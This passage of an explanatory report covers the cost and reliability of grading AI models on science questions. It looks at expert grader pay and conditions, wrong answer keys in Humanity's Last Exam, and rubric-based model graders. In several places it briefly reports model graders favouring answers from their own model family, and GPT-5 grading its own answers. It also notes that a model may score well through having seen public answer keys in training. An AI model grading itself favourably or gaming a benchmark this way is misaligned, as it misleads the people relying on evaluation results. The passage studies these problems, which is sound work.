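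Screening costs much more when the questions span many subfields. With 20 subfields instead of five, the evaluator would need 40 graders and would therefore have to screen 80 candidates. That would cost $108,000, as much as the grading, and each grader would have only 30 hours of grading to do.

### What precision costs

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 200 questions, that is about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

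Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The evaluator would have to find another 600 good ones, and the grading would cost $432,000 before overheads.

A cheaper way to narrow the interval is to use one expert per answer. The original $108,000 would then cover 400 questions, which would give an interval of about 5 points either way. As the previous section showed, this is usually the better use of money when comparing models.

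But the interval reflects only the luck of which questions are in the test. Grading errors lowered a true 60% to 57% in the earlier example, and adding questions would not shrink that gap. To reduce it, the evaluator needs better graders or a way to correct their mistakes.

The evaluator also has to pay again for every new model, because a grade applies only to the answer that the expert read. With two graders per answer, grading each new model costs $27,000 for 200 questions and $108,000 for 800.

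If the original graders have left by then, their replacements may be stricter or more lenient. A seven-point gap, like the one between typical HealthBench physicians, could hide a real improvement. The new graders could regrade some old answers to measure the difference. Regrading fifty answers, with two graders for each, would cost another $6,750.

### What experts earn

An evaluator can recruit academics directly, as First Proof did, or go through a company that finds experts for AI developers. One of the best known is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time experts. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that the work includes evaluating model answers, reviewing AI-generated work and demonstrating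 how to approach a problem.

Most public information about pay comes from job advertisements. The best overview is AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects listings from many companies. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. The median was $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible.

Rates depend on the field as well as the company. The top advertised rates in October 2026 were $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The table applies some of these rates to the 1,200 hours of grading in the first example.

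| Advertised role | Hourly rate | Cost of 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, median at Invisible | $37 | $44,400 |
| Biology PhD, Mercor listing from early 2026 | $60–$70 | $72,000–$84,000 |
| Mathematics and science, overall median | $90 | $108,000 |
| Software engineering, top rate | $120 | $144,000 |
| Condensed matter physics, top rate | $170 | $204,000 |
| Medicine and nursing, median at Handshake AI | $180 | $216,000 |

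Even one company's figures can be hard to reconcile. The table's listing for biologists comes from Mercor's own site, but a Mercor advertisement reposted on drjobs.ae offered biology PhDs $90 to $110 an hour. Mercor says its average contracted rate is $90 an hour, while EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts the October average at $110. These averages also cover lawyers, bankers and others, so they are a poor guide to what a physicist would charge for grading.

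Some advertisements give yearly pay instead. In October 2026, Mercor offered senior mathematicians $180,000 to $280,000 a year to review model outputs and write reference proofs (jobRxiv, *Mathematics Domain Expert*). That would be $87 to $135 an hour over a full working year of 2,080 hours. But the job is part-time contract work that Mercor can end early, so a mathematician may earn far less.

The highest rates attract the most attention, as in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Such rates are not a sound basis for a budget, although an evaluator may have to pay far more than the median when only a handful of specialists can do the grading.

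The companies also use the word "expert" loosely. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) quotes a November 2026 email from Mercor inviting him to join its "Generalist Expert talent network", whose members grade answers on general reasoning. Most such generalists would be non-expert graders on a question in quantum field theory, and paying them more would not make them experts.

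### How graders describe the work

For a 2026 magazine feature, which Longreads excerpted, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce or grade training data. Many had worked for Mercor, and most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They worked in many fields, few of them scientific, but the same companies also recruit scientists.

One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

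Projects often end suddenly. In askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer expected 20 hours of work a week for two months but got 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended without notice.

Dzieza traces the interruptions to the way developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a company to recruit chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, then wait while the developer sees how it affects the model. The developer may then ask for something different, or want only organic chemists, and everyone else loses the work.

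Pay can also fall. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor then offered workers a similar project at a lower rate. The graphic designer Dzieza interviewed about it had earned $21 an hour for labelling videos, and Mercor offered her $16 for what she considered the same job.

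Mercor told Business Insider that the outlet's information was "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. The company attributed many of the complaints to people who had expected something more like a full-time job.

Mercor also requires many contractors to install software that tracks their computer activity. The software can classify time as unproductive, and Mercor may then deduct it from their pay. The hiring companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, reports that some contractors find the surveillance intrusive and say they were "treated like cattle".

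The tracking can make the recorded hours less accurate. One contractor told Dzieza that he switched the software off while reading instructions so that he would appear to work faster. When he ran over the target time, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. An evaluator who relied on such records would underestimate how long careful grading takes.

Tight time targets may also lower quality. A retail specialist who wrote difficult questions for models saw her target fall from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. An expert who has to grade a derivation in half the time it needs may judge it by its length and confident tone, as a non-expert would.

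Contractors have filed three class-action lawsuits accusing Mercor of classifying them as independent contractors while controlling their work as an employer would. If the courts agree, companies like Mercor may have to pay overtime and benefits, which would probably make expert grading more expensive.

An evaluator who wants to test models year after year has a further reason to avoid short contracts. Replacing graders who have learned the rubric and shown that they can catch errors means paying for another round of screening. Keeping them may be cheaper, even if the evaluator pays them for weeks with little to grade.

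### Too few specialists

Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, which would buy over 44,000 hours of work at $90 an hour. An order of 1,200 hours is small by comparison, and the difficulty is finding the right people for each question.

Mercor's advertisement for mathematicians shows how much eligibility rules can shrink the pool of experts. Applicants needed a doctorate, a faculty post or an equivalent senior position, a strong publication record and a genuine specialism. They also had to live in the United States, and Mercor could not hire people on two common kinds of temporary work permission. An advertisement for physicists, reposted by aitrainer.work, limited applications to people with graduate degrees from the US, the UK, Canada or Western Europe.

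An evaluator can find more graders by dropping the conditions on where they live and where they studied, which have little to do with whether someone can spot a faulty proof. But in a subfield with 30 active specialists, some will be too busy, some will have written the question or worked with its author, and some will not want to help AI companies. A higher rate may persuade a few of them, but new specialists can't be trained before the results are due.

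Grading is also slow because specialists have other jobs. A San Francisco paediatrician mentioned by Bloomberg Law puts in about ten hours a week. If the ten graders in the first example did the same, they would need 12 weeks for 200 questions and 48 weeks for 800. First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October, so most people could easily have stopped using a model by the time a year of grading was finished.

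Hiring more graders would shorten the wait but raise the cost of screening, and it only works if there are more to hire. First Proof avoided most of the delay by bringing its referees together for two days, which required 30 mathematicians to be free at the same time.

### Conflicts of interest and confidentiality

The experts who are easiest to hire often gained their grading experience working for AI developers. Someone who helped train a model may grade it too generously, and may hope for more work from its developer.

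Removing the models' names reduces this problem but may not solve it. Suppose a chemist spent six months writing ideal answers for one developer. A model trained on those answers may explain reactions the way the chemist does, and the chemist could prefer its answers for that reason without recognising the model.

The usual remedy is to have graders declare their interests, but many of them can't. Mercor's managers call the customer "the client", and contractors often never learn who it is. Those who do are not allowed to tell anyone. One Mercor agreement, quoted by Dzieza, lets contractors say only that they provided expertise in their field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Even an honest grader may therefore give an evaluator an incomplete answer about which developers they have worked for.

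The companies that hire graders have their own business interests. Mercor, for example, publishes benchmarks that compare Meta's Muse Wonder with other developers' models, and Meta is one of its clients. This is not evidence that the scores are biased, but an evaluator who hires graders through such a company should find out who its other clients are.

The questions also need to stay confidential, because a test loses much of its value if its questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Every additional grader is another person who could pass them on. An evaluator can make graders sign an agreement, but people sometimes break such agreements. Contractors on OpenAI projects have given internal documents to journalists despite a ban on speaking to the press.

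Experts may also bring confidential knowledge. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that some contractors do this work alongside their regular jobs. In October 2025, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged that trade secrets could be compromised. The best person to judge an answer about a new catalyst may be someone whose employer is developing one. That person might know from unpublished data that the answer is wrong but be unable to write down why.

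### Graders who use AI

An evaluator who pays for an expert's judgement may get a chatbot's instead. The best recent evidence comes from Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one of them said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

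The reviewers who check the contractors' work are not allowed to use AI either. The ban covers translation tools, the writing assistant Grammarly, and AI detectors, which are unreliable according to the instructions. To spot AI use, reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

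Two of Cox's sources had worked for Mercor. The company said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. But its advertisement for mathematicians requires "hands-on use of large language models" in their own work, so the people it recruits are used to asking chatbots for help.

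Cox's evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors, none of whom are known to have graded graduate-level science, so it doesn't show how common the practice is among scientists. Experts who are interested in the question may be less tempted to take a shortcut, but their tasks are harder and take longer, which makes one more attractive. The retail specialist in Dzieza's feature began using chatbots when her target time fell, and used a second one to check whether her work sounded AI-written.

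Even modest use of AI by expert graders could make them pass many more wrong answers. Suppose experts pass 10% of wrong answers when they grade by themselves, and a chatbot passes 60%. If the experts rely on the chatbot for one answer in five, they will pass 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of wrong answers, twice as many as they would by themselves.

Measures of agreement would not reveal that graders are consulting chatbots. Two graders who use the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, so their kappa may even rise. A grader might also paste an answer into the model that wrote it, which would then be grading itself. And pasting a secret question into a public chatbot discloses it to the chatbot's developer.

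A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Testing graders on answers with known grades would expose this quickly. If half of 20 such answers are correct, someone who passes or fails them at random has a 0.6% chance of grading 16 or more correctly.

A grader who uses a good chatbot is harder to catch, because the chatbot may grade most of the known answers correctly. The evaluator could include errors that current models overlook but a specialist would notice, such as the one in the First Proof solution that applied an "almost every" result to every starting position. The evaluator would need to replace these errors as models improve. A short call with graders about a few of their written reasons also helps, since someone who has worked through a derivation can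 usually explain where it fails.

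## Does an answer key written in advance solve the problem?

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using experts only once. The experts write questions with short answers and check one another's work, and the evaluator records the answers in a key. Anyone can then score any number of models without hiring an expert. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, describes this kind of evaluation as "low-cost" because a computer can do the grading.

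An answer key written in advance saves a lot of time and money. At the rates used in the previous section, having two experts grade the answers to 2,500 questions would take 3,750 hours and cost $337,500 for each model. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark with that many questions, offered its contributors $500,000 in prizes, and its answer key can be used to grade every model.

The drawback is that mistakes last. An expert grader who slips misjudges one answer, but a wrong key misjudges every model that anyone tests.

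### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

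About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest need an exact answer, such as a formula or a number. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models of the time. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question qualified if no more than one model got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

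Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and a group of trusted reviewers made the final selection. According to the instructions, a review would take an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five. Whether the key was correct therefore depended mainly on the person who wrote the question.

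The difficulty test made this riskier, because a question with a wrong key looks very hard. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 3% of them, or 2,100, had wrong keys. Models would rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all 2,100 would pass the test and make up about 16% of the 13,000. Contributors probably tried some questions more than once, so the real numbers will differ, but any test that keeps only the questions models fail will concentrate errors.

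After releasing the questions for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers invited the public to report errors and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample in full. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and announced the final set of 2,500 questions in April 2025.

### How many keys are wrong?

To estimate how many errors remained, the organisers asked experts from US research universities to check a sample of 200 questions. Question writers could defend their questions when an expert objected. The organisers removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem they had found, then checked another 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the questions in the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

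The research organisation FutureHouse got a higher figure for chemistry and biology. It used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research, and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers responded by reviewing biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found disagreement on about 18%.

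Much of the gap comes from how the two groups counted. Phan and colleagues report that their 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. They argue for using several reviewers because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. That is a good reason not to trust a single objection, but the contributors who defended their questions also had a stake in keeping them. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, so the key may be right even if no one else can confirm it.

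In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and language models attempted the question eight times. For questions that needed repair, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and Alibaba's own experts chose the final version. The team accepted 668 questions as published, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

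The number of correct keys could be higher than 668, because many repairs changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If nothing else affected its score, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

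Physicists found fewer errors in their own subject. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

| Who checked | Questions | Share with a problem | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of the public set | 15.4% | Experts disagreed with the key |
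| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% | Experts disagreed with the key |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% | Answer wrong or misleading |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16% | Answer wrong or unphysical |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | About 26% (implied) | Question or answer changed |

The last figure includes corrections to notation, so it probably overstates the share of wrong keys.

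### What the errors look like

Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects into 19 types: five for questions, ten for worked solutions and four for answers. Most faulty answers were incorrect, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% were errors of notation or terminology that obscured the meaning, while in physics 57% were ambiguities or contradictions.

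Some answers in the key were simply wrong. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brain.

Others are open to argument. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked what fraction of the drafted words the second model should accept if both are the same model. The key had "less than 1", because rounding on real hardware makes the two copies differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the question should have specified whether it was about theory or real hardware.

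Yeadon and colleagues describe a similar problem with a question on metal fatigue. Answering it requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million. One million is equally standard, but a model that uses it scores zero.

### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose a share w of the keys is wrong. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and m the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. If the model does equally well on both kinds of question, then

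observed score = a(1 − w) + m·w

If a fraction w of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w, because it never matches a wrong key. For example, it scores 85% when 15% of the keys are wrong.

Wrong keys matter more as models improve. If 15% of keys are wrong and no model's answer happens to match a wrong key, a model that answers 10% of questions correctly loses 1.5 points, and one that answers 80% correctly loses 12. When HLE came out, the best model scored 13.4%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 54.9%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from an independent tester. That 0.6-point lead means little, because repairing the test raised earlier models' scores by 8 to 12 points. By November, the tester's overall index included a version of HLE called HLE-Diamond (Artificial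 Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

The better model can also score lower. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 150 of which have wrong keys. Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and never matches a wrong key. Model B answers 76% correctly but matches 40% of the wrong keys.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from 850 correct keys | 680 | 646 |
| Points from 150 wrong keys | 0 | 60 |
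| Score | 68.0% | 70.6% |

B might match so many wrong keys because it makes the same textbook mistakes as the people who wrote them. It might also have seen the keys in its training data, since HLE is public. The organisers keep a second set of questions private partly to detect this.

HLE-Verified provides a real but milder example of the distortion. On the original versions of the changed questions, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by 20.0% to 14.4%. On the repaired versions, GPT-5.2 won by 52.5% to 50.2%. Over all the text-only questions, Opus 4.6's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5, but none of the seven models changed rank.

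Language models helped with the repairs, so some of the new answers may reflect mistakes that models tend to share. Those mistakes would raise every model's score, and the increase would look like an improvement in the test.

### Finding and fixing wrong keys

The program that marks the answers will not detect a wrong key. HLE's organisers used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the key, and told it not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. These instructions keep a weak grader from overruling a correct key, but they also mean that when the key is wrong, a correct answer is always marked wrong.

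One way to find wrong keys is to look for questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the 69 disputed keys were wrong and that the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The method is less useful for harder questions, where models may all be wrong or give different answers. It also can't find a wrong key that the models agree with.

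A more dependable check is to have a second expert solve each question without seeing the answer. At two hours per question and $90 an hour, this would cost $450,000 for 2,500 questions. Adding that to what HLE spent on prizes would nearly double the total, but the check would still cost less than having two experts grade two models.

Once someone finds an error in the answer key, the evaluator can correct it and re-mark every saved answer in minutes, whereas an expert grader who turns out to have misunderstood a topic has to reread each answer. If the question also has to be reworded, the models must answer it again.

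### Correct answers with errors in the working

Even a perfect key covers only the final answer. To study what it misses, Yeadon and colleagues examined how models reached their answers. They selected 79 physics questions from HLE that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to each question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions.

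The researchers corrected 14 of the 79 keys. They then needed labels for 237 solutions, showing whether each final answer was correct and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two AI models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 challenged them and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solutions independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The study's lead author combined the physicists' labels with the models' and settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

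| | No error in the working | Error in the working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 83 |

Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (about 16%) had an error in the working. Most of these errors did little harm. Eight were in an approach the model abandoned or a step it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer.

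Only two solutions reached the correct answer without a valid argument. One question was about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument's vibrations, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model inferred "down" from a decrease in amplitude, which was the wrong quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a set are below 14. The model treated two of the values as identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

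Marking only the final answer made little difference to the comparison of models here. Such cases were more common in the field theory set of Liu and colleagues, so the rate depends on the questions and on how strictly the grader reads. Someone who wants to reuse a derivation would care about more than these two cases, because a side remark that is harmless in one problem may be the key step in another.

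### Why not mark the working too?

Experts agree much less about the working than about the answer. Before the main study, six annotators labelled the same 18 solutions:

| What the annotators judged | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the working contains an error | 85.9% |
| Which step contains the first error | 43.4% |
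| The same, counting adjacent steps as agreement | 64.3% |

They disagreed most about how to treat ideas that a model tries and then drops. The researchers decided that making a false statement along the way counts as an error, but trying a bad approach does not.

The main study had the same difficulty. When the physicists and the AI debate both named a faulty step, they agreed on the step 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The lead author had to decide the label himself for 16 of the 24 correct answers with flawed working, so the count of 24 is less certain than the number of correct answers.

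### What happens when a grader trusts a false key

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the correct answer helps model graders check the working. Eight model graders looked for errors in the 237 solutions, first without a key and then with the correct answer and a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. The answer key raised it from 63.7% to 79.6%, but helped the graders catch errors only when the final answer was wrong. The share of those solutions that they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed working, the share fell by 8.3 points, with an interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. A program that only compared final answers would have scored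 88.8% and missed all 24.

The researchers then gave seven of the graders false keys for 82 solutions with wrong final answers, telling them that each of those answers was known to be correct. The false keys lowered the share of solutions the graders flagged by 65.9 percentage points compared with the true key, and by 38.9 points compared with no key.

In 177 of the flawed solutions, a grader working without a key had identified the exact step containing the error. The graders passed only two of these solutions when they had the true key, but 98 when they had the false key.

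False keys also made graders find errors that did not exist. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer from another model as the key for 50 sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a particular sound step in the middle of the solution. Anyone who read the grader's report would see a specific objection to the physics and might not think to question the key.

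A more capable grader was no less likely to be misled by a false answer key. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight graders at finding errors without a key, but the share of the 82 flawed solutions it flagged fell from 83% without a key to 19% with a false one.

In this subject, 16 of the 99 answer keys were wrong. A grader that has been told a key is correct will reasonably rely on it, so when a model makes the same mistake as the key's author, the grader will tend to approve the reasoning as well as the answer. An evaluator can guard against this by having the grader judge the solution before it sees the key, and sending the question to an expert if that judgment conflicts with the key.

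### What short answers leave out

HLE's organisers had no good way to grade explanations or proofs, so they told reviewers to give the lowest score to questions that began "Explain why..." or "Give a proof of...". Each question also needed a single answer that experts accept. This rule excludes unsettled questions, including many about high-temperature superconductors.

Contributors can sometimes rework a question that calls for an explanation so that it has a short answer. One HLE question describes a three-step chemical reaction, and the model must give the type of each step in a fixed notation. Answering requires a lot of chemistry knowledge, but the model doesn't have to explain why the reaction takes that route.

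The conversion can also remove the difficult part. For example, if the key to the earlier question about whether hydrogen tunnels in a reaction with an iron catalyst contained only "yes" or "no", a model could use the false rule about a factor of 7 and still get full marks half the time by luck. Adding options makes a lucky guess less likely but still possible. HLE has about 600 multiple-choice questions, and random guessing among five options would get about 120 right, which is worth 4.8 points on the whole test.

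Writing an answer key for experimental designs is even harder. To test for tunnelling, one chemist might measure the reaction rate with hydrogen and deuterium at several temperatures. Another might add tritium, a still heavier isotope, and compare all three. Either design could work, unless it lacks a necessary control. Even if the key listed every good design its author could think of, a grader following it would reject a better one that the author had not considered.

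Some scientific work consists mostly of such judgements, such as deciding what a new result implies when earlier papers conflict. Kosmos was much less accurate on statements of this kind than on data analysis, so a model's score on short-answer questions may be a poor measure of how well it does this work. Scale Labs also cautions that a high score on HLE would not by itself show that a model can do research independently. To test that, an evaluator needs longer answers, a rubric, and a grader who can apply the rubric to answers that the rubric's author did not foresee.

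## Can language models do the grading instead?

Usually, experts write the rubric and a model applies it. Experts then grade a sample of the same answers so the evaluator can see how often the model grades incorrectly. As with an answer key, experts do most of their work only once, but a rubric can be used to grade explanations and experimental plans as well as single values.

### Putting the expertise into the rubric

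*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia, shows how much work the rubrics take. It has 80 tasks, divided equally among physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The physics and chemistry experts had doctorates or equivalent experience. Each expert set a task they might give a junior colleague, wrote 15 to 60 criteria for a good answer, and marked three models' answers yes or no on every criterion. They were not allowed to use language models at any stage. The experts made 7,347 of these judgements, which works out at about 31 criteria per task.

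Each task took 10 to 20 hours. At 15 hours a task and $90 an hour, the whole set would cost $108,000, as much as grading four models in the earlier example. But the evaluator can reuse the rubrics for every new model.

Most of the expertise goes into deciding what a good answer must contain. One finance criterion requires the answer to say that breaching a certain fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. A grader can check whether the answer says this without knowing whether it is true. This helps explain why the experts agreed. When two more experts from the same field marked 1,127 of the pairs again, kappa was 0.912, compared with 0.28 for the scientists who judged criticisms of *Nature* papers.

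The model graders saw only the answer and one criterion at a time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2% on a measure that rewards agreement with the experts and deducts points for favouring particular models, since models tend to prefer answers from their own family. It cost at most $41.46 to run. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored 1.5 points less and cost 50 cents. When Wang, Jung and colleagues let the graders reason for longer, the graders generally agreed more with the experts but also showed more favouritism.

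Because the criteria are narrow, an answer can meet all 31 and still contain a serious error that none of them mentions. CLINB's model grader often missed unsupported claims in a similar way.

OpenAI's FrontierScience uses broader criteria, which leave more to the grader's judgement. GPT-5 marks all the research answers. Wang and colleagues report that model judgements "did not meaningfully differ" from human ones when both used the rubric. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers, and it tied for the highest score on these problems, 25%. A grader from another developer would have avoided the risk of GPT-5 favouring its own answers.

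With a pass mark of seven points out of ten, a small grading mistake can also change whether an answer passes. If GPT-5 gives a full point where an expert would give half, an answer worth 6.5 points will pass.

Experts can reduce the judgement required by also writing a reference answer. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract what the reference and the answer being graded each said about every item on a checklist, and a model grader then compared them item by item. Two model graders agreed closely with each other on four tasks, including descriptions of molecules and proteins (kappa 0.81 to 0.89), but this doesn't show that they agreed with experts. The checklists also took a lot of expert time, more than ten hours for one on summarising legal cases.

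### What a sample check can reveal

The UK AI Security Institute found a serious problem by checking a small sample. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which a model writes step-by-step laboratory instructions, for example for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread through pollen.

The rubric runs from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The model grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement the answer fails to meet. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible. The institute ran the grader ten times on each answer and took the median.

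The grader judged 86% of the petunia plans from o1-preview, a 2024 model, to be feasible. Human experts then graded a small sample of the plans it had passed and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the plan didn't name a specific vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required one and the experts applied it strictly, but the grader tended to accept a generic vector. Taking the median of ten runs removes occasional slips, but not a mistake that the grader makes nearly every time.

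An evaluator who finds such a disagreement can drop the requirement or state that a generic vector fails. Pencharz and colleagues say that these problems are hard to foresee and tend to appear as new models write more detailed answers. Their graders correlated strongly with experts only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions, and little of that work carried over to the next task.

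The graders also marked down valid methods that the rubric's author had not listed. A sample drawn only from passed answers cannot show how often that happens.

### Five ways to instruct a model grader

Better instructions might seem the obvious remedy. Dev and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, tested five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the question, the answer and the rubric in one prompt, and returns a score.
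- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader judges each item in a separate prompt, and a program adds up the points.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program gives each one a weight.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that produce the smallest errors on practice answers.

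The study used four sets of work that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, answers to 48 biology questions, and 70 attempts by AI agents at a computational biology task. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest grader overall. Each number is the average difference between the model's score and the expert's, as a fraction of the scale, so 0.1 means one point on a ten-point scale.

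| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | Biology agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | – | 0.187 | – |

The simplest method was the best or nearly the best on every set. Extra detail in the rubric rarely helped and sometimes made the grading much worse, which fits Lin's finding that detailed criteria added nothing once the grader had the official answer. Smaller models were an exception on the biology questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it judged one item at a time, perhaps because it had trouble keeping track of a long rubric.

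Two of the elaborate methods, criteria decomposition and prompt optimisation, used practice answers that GPT-4.1 had written to deserve a particular score. Dev and colleagues suspect that both adapted too closely to these artificial answers and then did poorly on real ones. An evaluator who tunes a grader should therefore use real model answers.

### Better than a non-expert?

For the biology questions, Dev and colleagues also recruited three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. The assistants used the same rubric as the model grader, and their average error was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1.

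Each assistant took about four hours and cost $240. GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost 16 cents, or 1/1,500 as much. Even at the rates of a crowd-work website, a person would have cost 400 times as much as the model. These figures exclude the cost of writing the rubrics and obtaining the expert grades used to measure the graders' accuracy.

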